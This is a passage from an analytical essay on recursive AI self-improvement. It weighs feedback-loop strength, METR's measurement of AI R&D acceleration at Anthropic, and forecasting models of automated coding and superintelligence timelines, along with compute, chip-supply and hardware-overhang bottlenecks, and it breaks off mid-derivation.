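Ord's theorem describes behaviour at infinity. A more practical question is whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of people and chips behind it stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration. The paper traces two paths by which a gain in algorithmic efficiency affects later gains. The first is direct, as past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The second runs through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms.

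The strength of a link is its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when its input rises by 1%. Multiply the elasticities along a path to get the path's strength, and add the strengths of all the paths to get the total. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. In the simple growth equation, the total is r, but here it can change over time. For example, suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half, and the acceleration then stops.

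A longer version of the condition adds loops through the economy, in which more capable AI earns money that buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their numerical estimate because these loops would be slower.

### AGI may not be the trigger

This condition does not include AGI. Burtsev (2026) makes this explicit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a measure like the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of new infections that each infection causes. He starts with how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, multiplies it by the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the result is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

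A company could push the number above 1 by testing and adopting AI's ideas more efficiently, without making its models more intelligent. An AI could also do all the cognitive work that people do and still leave the number below 1, if the remaining research were hard enough. Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop needs only the narrow ability to improve algorithms. If AGI were late because AI remained poor at handling people, for example, the loop might still run away on schedule. The start of the explosion would then have a sensitivity of 0 to AGI's arrival date, although a superintelligence that had to excel at everything would still be delayed by the missing abilities.

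Burtsev simulated five cases, measuring capability on a scale from today's level to the limit of current methods. He placed AGI halfway up the scale and superintelligence four fifths of the way up. He set the case without feedback to reach AGI in 24 years, in line with expert surveys. The other settings are illustrative, so the results are not forecasts. The peak values below follow from his formula.

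| Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the number is above 1 only between about a tenth and three tenths of the way along the scale, and it has fallen to about 0.74 by the time AGI arrives. The self-amplifying period therefore begins and ends before AGI, but it produces a permanent lead of many years. In the second row, the number never reaches 1, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

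The table also shows that how much a late AGI delays superintelligence depends on why AGI is late. If the peak is 1.1 instead of 2.1, AGI comes 4.5 years later and superintelligence almost 14 years later, or about three years for each year of AGI's delay. A complete pause would have delayed both by the same amount. Weak feedback slows progress both before and after AGI, and it adds more delay after AGI because that period is longer.

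In this model, more money and more researchers make capability rise faster without changing the reproduction number, because they speed up both the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas. However much a company spends, the delay before a gain produces a better research system limits how fast amplification can happen. If that delay is six months, a small lead takes at least six months to double at a reproduction number of 2, and at least three and a half years at 1.1.

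The loop can also extend across companies. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, through published work, shared tools or departing staff. Each gain then leads to 1.1 further gains in total, which is above the threshold of 1, even though neither laboratory reaches it alone. Measuring only one company could therefore miss a loop that is already strong enough to run away across the industry.

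### How strong the feedback has been

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of where AI research stood, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At the rates they used, research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort went with about 1% more efficiency. Judging from past models, raising efficiency by 15% adds about one point to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point gain leads to at least 15% more research effort, which is eventually enough to produce the next point.

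Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point the models gained actually made engineers about 9% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, and at that rate each point leads to a little under 0.6 of another. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average, and the response has been rising, so the latest points may each have raised productivity by more than that.

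In *Where's the intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times its current strength to run away, whereas the figures above imply a factor of less than two.

Better evidence would come from randomly assigning people different AI models and comparing their research, as Cunningham and colleagues had asked for. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since tried this on a small scale. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes its pilot, in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the two models were about four points apart, that would amount to 15% a point. But a task with a clear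 numerical goal suits AI unusually well, and research that waits on long experiments would gain less.

Anthropic publishes several measures of its own, all of which are rising. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an October securities filing, it reported that a similar measure was more than 45 times its 2024 level in the third quarter. Research did not become 45 times faster, so the amount of code is a poor guide to the strength of the loop.

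Other measures track research more directly. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the forecaster Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

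The 26% figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 35% faster. The staff surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

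### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

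The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

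Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

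METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The 80% is the weakest of the main figures because outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The remaining public evidence shows that benchmark scores rose faster but doesn't decisively show why.

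Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more is needed. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so if those grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is unchanged, research labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

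### Why a speed-up is not yet a runaway

A loop well below the threshold can double the pace of progress. Suppose each gain from people and new chips leads, through AI's help, to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large as the original, then an eighth, and so on. Together these add up to twice the original gain, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. If people and chips stop supplying the original gains, the extra progress soon fades too.

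By the same arithmetic, a loop that returns 0.56 of each gain, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues estimate, makes progress 2.3 times as fast. Their conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself is compatible with METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled. Even if the pace had tripled, the loop would need to return only two thirds of each gain. Naam's figure is harder to reconcile with METR's. If he measures strength in the same way, the loop returns between a tenth and a fifth of each gain, and AI would be making progress only 11% to 25% faster. That fits the bottom of METR's range, but not a doubling caused mostly by AI.

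The inputs have also changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Part of any speed-up at such a company comes from moving chips to a new use, and the company can move only a limited share of its chips.

Cotra explains that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to keep progress at double speed, because the human workforce is growing no faster than before while discoveries now use up easy ideas at twice the old rate. In the growth equation, suppose that a new generation of AI tools doubles k once and for all. Progress doubles at first whether r is 0.5 or 1.2. If r is 0.5, the percentage growth rate is back where it was by the time capability has risen fourfold. If r is 1.2, the growth rate instead rises by a further 15% with every doubling of capability.

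More data would only partly distinguish them. Ord's blow-up condition depends on the sum of the waiting times at every level, including levels that nobody has reached, so no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an asymptote. If growth were 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date, even though the first few months would look like the start of an asymptote. Burtsev similarly argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. For example, a loop with a strength just above 1 may at first be too slow to notice.

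The choice of measure can mislead as well. If a benchmark records how long an AI can work before it makes a mistake, the score goes to infinity when the AI becomes perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test, even if it still can't learn a new job. Tests also run out of difficult tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

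The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how much each of several AI generations raises the productivity of the next round of research, after allowing for extra chips and staff. If that contribution kept rising faster than the research got harder, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be strong. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, especially for their main training runs, because a loop that takes only weeks has less room to speed up than one that takes a year.

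## Which delays inside AI research move the forecasts

The growth equation treats AI research as a single activity that speeds up as AI improves. But a laboratory needs code, good judgement about which experiments to run, chips to run them on, training data, and eventually factories that make more chips. Any of these could come late while the others stay on schedule. "AGI is late" might mean that coding agents have stalled or that chip supply has, and these two delays change the models' forecasts by very different amounts.

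### From automated coding to superintelligence

The most detailed public forecast of this kind is the *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the earlier scenario *AI 2027*. The group revised the model's dates in November 2026. The model divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages and has no single date for AGI.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. An AI meets this milestone if a present-day AI company could dismiss all its human coders, give the AI 5% of its chips, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. To estimate when that will happen, the model extends the trend in AI's "time horizon", which METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI completes at a given success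 rate. The model then adjusts the trend for changes in the growth of chips and staff, and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

The second stage automates research taste, the forecasters' term for choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the company's best human researcher in taste while using 1% of the company's chips. How long this stage takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly taste improves after that.

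In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the end point is superintelligence. In the model, this means an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Better coding matters less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments, so most of the feedback comes from better research taste. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, so taste alone wouldn't cause runaway progress. In 38% of his simulations, though, the doublings get shorter.

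Coding is the most automated part of AI research so far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Delays in coding and delays in taste affect the arrival of superintelligence differently. If coding agents stall for two years while larger training runs keep improving the AI's taste, the Automated Coder will have better taste when it arrives than if it had arrived on time. That shortens the second stage, so superintelligence is delayed by less than two years. If taste stalls instead, the Automated Coder can arrive on schedule and the whole delay falls on the later stages, so coding benchmarks alone would give no warning of it.

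### What moved the larger model's dates

The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend has the greatest effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, assumes that the trend is faster than exponential, because an AI that eventually beats people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. When he assumed exponential growth instead and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. But the trend has steepened recently, and with a doubling time of about four months, even exponential growth gives 2030.

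The forecast depends heavily on whether successive doublings of AI's time horizon speed up or slow down. Suppose AI needs 20 more doublings and the next one takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, the wait is ten years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 4.4 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is almost 29. These cases are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data. It is also unclear how many doublings are needed. Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month would be enough or a hundred years would be required, a difference of about ten doublings.

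Changes to the model itself moved its dates by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, using Lifland's settings and a stricter coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder. The forecast had moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group attributed the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay to the Superhuman Coder |
|---|---|
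| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Slower growth in chips and staff would be a real delay, though the table combines the two. More than half of the one-year change in the last row also reflects real events, because AI's time horizon had grown more slowly than the group's old settings predicted. The other two changes correct mistakes or omissions. The largest correction came partly from including diminishing returns to software research, which the old model had accidentally omitted, and partly from a lower estimate of how much early AI helps. METR has since estimated that the recent pace of progress at Anthropic is about twice the old pace.

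New data can also bring dates forward. An older model by Tom Davidson estimated how much computing AGI would need by comparison with the brain. It gave a date of 2040 when he built it. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Kwa's simpler model

The larger model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, complained that one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter precisely. In February 2026, he proposed an eight-parameter alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

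Kwa's model drops the time horizon and consists of two equations. The first gives the rate at which software improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is 0.9, the same staff can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find.

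The second equation gives the automated fraction:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(CS / E)

CS is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. v is how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

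He made three deliberately cautious choices: AI automates a growing share of the research but never all of it, automated tasks can't stand in for tasks that still need people, and no faster-than-exponential trend is built in. Even so, the median forecast is that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

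Kwa varied one parameter at a time and found that only two made much difference: the speed of automation and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β). Slow automation pushes the date to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and raising β to 0.9 gives 2034. Both values are near the top of his ranges. A date after 2036 therefore requires both parameters to be unfavourable, unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it. The split between labour and computing power hardly matters, because both are growing fast.

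That last result needs care because the analysis doesn't test what happens if computing power stops growing fast. Computing power follows the same path in every simulation, growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The number of staff also follows a fixed path, doubling every year until 2029 and then growing by 10% a year. Changing those paths, with every other parameter at the middle of its range, gives the following dates.

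| Change to the paths | AI can do 99% of the research |
|---|---|
| None | start of 2033 |
| The staff doesn't grow in 2028 and never makes up the loss | about 2 months later |
| Chips don't grow in 2029, then resume a year behind schedule | about 11 months later |
| Chips never grow after the start of 2029 | the 2070s |

The sensitivity is about 0.9 for a missing year of chips and less than 0.2 for a missing year of hiring. In the last row, AI can still do 97% of the work by 2038, but adding the last two percentage points through software alone takes decades. Kwa's confidence in a date before 2036 therefore depends on chip factories and the money to fill data centres, at least for the next few years.

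Kwa acknowledges that his model has limits. It treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it forecasts the automation of research but gives little information about progress from there to superintelligence. If superhuman taste made research vastly more efficient, progress after 2032 would be faster than his equations allow. He also built the model in about fifteen hours, and most of its ranges are educated guesses.

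### How much automated labour is worth

Kwa's first equation shows why chips matter so much. If AI goes from doing none of the research tasks to doing 99% of them, the human staff can concentrate on the last 1%, so the labour term rises 100-fold. Kwa thinks labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined contribution of labour and chips. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.2, research output rises by a factor of 100^0.2, or only about 2.5. Automating 99.9% of tasks would raise it about fourfold.

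Computing power has a larger effect on research output, with an exponent of about 0.7. Ten times as many chips would raise output fivefold, and that increase in chips takes less than two and a half years if their number grows 2.6-fold a year. In the middle case above, chip growth multiplies research output by more than 100 by 2035, while automation multiplies it by about three.

The exponent is small because AI researchers can't tell in advance which ideas will succeed and have to train models to find out. Even ten thousand brilliant assistants would soon be waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

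### Would scarce chips stop a software explosion?

In Kwa's forecast, many new chips arrive every year. The harder case is an intelligence explosion so fast that the chip supply hardly changes during it. Whether this is possible depends on how well human and AI labour can replace computing power in research.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input sets a ceiling. A common formula for research output is

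Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is computing power and a is the weight on labour. The parameter ρ equals 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity, so it is negative for complements and zero when the elasticity is exactly 1. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| ρ | Weight on labour | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
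|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | one half | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | one half | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | one half | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | one half | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | one half | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0 | one fifth | 2.5 | 16 | no limit |

Epoch AI's sceptical argument starts from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as now. Diminishing returns would then slow it down again.

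Davidson answered this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists estimated the manufacturing figure from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover only increases in the number of workers, whereas AI would supply smarter and faster ones as well. Companies tend to find ways around a scarce input when they have time to reorganise, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. Davidson also finds a ceiling of six implausible, because unlimited talent could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn from smaller ones and optimise every part of the system.

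Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, as the table shows, the bottleneck has little effect on the first hundredfold increase in labour but a large effect later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI will achieve a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. So he takes the objection seriously, but expects the bottleneck to have its main effect late.

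The last row of the table complicates both positions. It has no ceiling, yet a hundredfold increase in labour yields less than it does at ρ = −0.4 with equal weights. Davidson assumed equal weights throughout. If Kwa's lower weight is nearer the truth, chips could hold back the early stages even when labour is a fairly good substitute for them.

### Attempts to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI company data. They collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and they asked how strongly companies had shifted from researchers to computing in response.

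When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and chips are good substitutes and a software explosion is at least possible. But useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so they also counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. That gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have set one off unaided. They consider that fairly implausible.

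Both results depend on a poorly supported assumption. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. The figures may differ partly because their definitions differ. Using the wrong ratio would change the elasticities only if the true ratio changed over the decade, and it would affect the second estimate most. By fixing the ratio, Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

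Davidson thinks the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Algorithms kept improving regardless. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the leading companies were also hiring very fast, and the extra researchers may have made up for the drop in experiments.

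In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the evidence on substitution between staff and chips inconclusive, and suggested asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Chan and colleagues concluded the same year that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they couldn't tell whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and automated research might improve those predictions.

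*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, within a range from 0 to 0.83, so tasks that still need people hold back the rest. For an explosion to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the compute needed to run AI must fall fast enough. Otherwise, a fixed stock of chips is spread thinly over more tasks. Both requirements are met in 49% of the simulations, and the second is harder to meet in 80% of them.

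In those simulations, uncertainty about how fast the time horizon is growing accounts for almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, although it is the main source of uncertainty in Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45%. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it happens in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and omits the chips their experiments need, which are the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The 49% therefore shouldn't be taken as the probability of an explosion.

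### The supply of chips

Kwa's assumption of 2.6-fold growth a year is close to recent experience. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. Quarterly chip sales have grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, but only since 2024, as You shows in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth in the total must eventually settle at the same rate as growth in sales.

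Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. If both rates continued for three years, companies could run almost a hundred times as many AI workers on less than eighteen times the raw computing power. The number of AI workers would grow faster than the computing power available to test their ideas, and experiments would start to become a bottleneck.

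Researchers also compete with customers for chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company can respond by giving its researchers a smaller share of its chips, so research could slow even while the world's chip supply keeps growing on schedule.

The supply of computing power could also slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so American politics has an outsized effect on supply. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Those cancellations are small compared with the whole build-out, but a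 national moratorium would be closer to the 2029 freeze in the table of dates.

### Better algorithms and more data

Better algorithms may have contributed more than chips to AI progress over the past few years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that they have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

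That affects outside estimates of algorithmic progress, which are inferred from capability and training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that a given capability needs about six times less training compute each year. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. A thousandfold gain takes more than six years at threefold a year and three years at tenfold. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute behind recent models by a growing margin, they have attributed some algorithmic progress to chips, and the true rate is higher than they think. A higher rate would make an explosion more likely, since efficiency is the harder of the two requirements to meet in the 2026 simulations.

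A chip shortage could still slow AI research. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for the field, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. Some algorithms also help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis that found gains of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. They also describe an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement has no effect until training runs are large enough. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods but have to wait for the chips needed to use them.

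Data may be a separate constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress after 2028. Developers already avoid part of this shortage by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training them on the successes. This method suits mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but it helps less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. A shortage of data could therefore delay an AI that is better than people at everything without delaying the research loop.

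The AI Futures Project doesn't model data separately and assumes that it improves in step with algorithms. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he manually moved to mid-2032, mainly to account for data shortages and unknown errors in the model. He didn't say how much of the adjustment was for data, but he expected that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast only "a bit".

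### Robots and chip factories

A software explosion doesn't need robots, because it uses existing chips and data centers to produce better software. If robotics were ten years late, AI could still become superintelligent on time, so the date of the Singularity in Good's sense would have a sensitivity of 0 to robotics delays.

It is less clear whether delays in building chip factories move the forecasts, because they matter only if the software loop can't reach the singularity alone. If the loop stalls because it can't run enough experiments, further progress requires more chips, and Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

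The AI Futures Model omits all of this, including the effect of AI on the wider economy. Lifland thinks that even a year of automated chip design and production might make a substantial difference. Partly for this reason, he puts the probability that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%. He raised the one-year probability much less, from 26% to 30%, which fits the idea that factories mainly speed up the slower cases.

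Physical production matters far more if the Singularity means a change in how people live. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI that is superhuman at everything may not greatly speed up technology, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve the results. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each person. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe an acceleration confined to algorithms and similar tasks that computers can check, with little effect on economic output.

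Superintelligence could shorten the physical stage by designing better robots and factories, but some of the work would remain. Suppose rebuilding the economy takes a billion capable robots and the first factories produce a million. Reaching a billion would take about ten more doublings, or ten years if the robots can double their number every year, even with a superintelligence designing them. Getting the design a year late would add one year to the wait, while a doubling time of two years instead of one would add about ten.

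## Whether a later AGI would be followed by a faster rise

If AGI is ten years late because nobody has found the right software, factories can keep making chips in the meantime. Once the software exists, companies could run far more AI researchers, on faster machines, than they could have ten years earlier, so superintelligence might follow AGI more quickly. The Singularity would then be delayed by less than ten years. The accumulated chips are called an overhang, meaning a stock of one input that builds up while another is missing.

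### The software-limited case

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a popular argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, because computers as powerful as a brain would become cheap within a few decades and the software would follow within two more decades. Critics usually attacked the second step, since people can have fast hardware without knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right.

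Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that an early singularity should be gradual and a late one sharp. If hardware is holding AI back, the first human-level AI will appear about when the largest affordable computer can run it. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is holding AI back, hardware will have improved past the level of a brain by the time the first AI appears. That AI could then run in many copies, or much faster than a person, almost immediately. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also thought that a software-limited AI might run far faster than people from the start.

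Kokotajlo made a similar remark in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published its model. He wrote that part of him thought takeoff on long timelines should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently. The new AI researchers would then have large efficiency gains to find.

The contrast between an early and a late AGI is weaker for today's AI than Sandberg supposed, because training a model now takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. On those figures, a company that used all its chips to train an AGI could run more than a thousand copies of it as soon as training ended. Even an early AGI would therefore start with a hardware overhang, though a smaller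 one than a late AGI would have.

A company with an AGI could also move chips from serving customers to research, if it was willing to lose the revenue, so it wouldn't need idle chips. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that frontier companies were worried they had bought too little computing power, so they weren't stockpiling unused chips.

Sandberg's explanation of why software might be late also counts against a sharp rise afterwards. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten, because insights build on one another and experiments take time. If that is true of people, it should be largely true of copies of an AI. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies, but it wouldn't shorten the experiments. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization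 constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that a second research team may repeat the first team's work.

### How large the effect could be

In the growth equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, extra computing power raises k. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes k proportional to computing power raised to an exponent, but holds computing power constant because it assumes that AI's efficiency will grow much faster than computing power during takeoff. Holding it constant is reasonable for a takeoff of a few weeks, but over several years the growth of computing power can matter a great deal.

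Suppose that k grows exponentially at a rate c, so that k = k₀eᶜᵗ. Takeoff starts at date s, always from the same capability, and reaches superintelligence at date T. Rearranging the growth equation and adding up both sides gives

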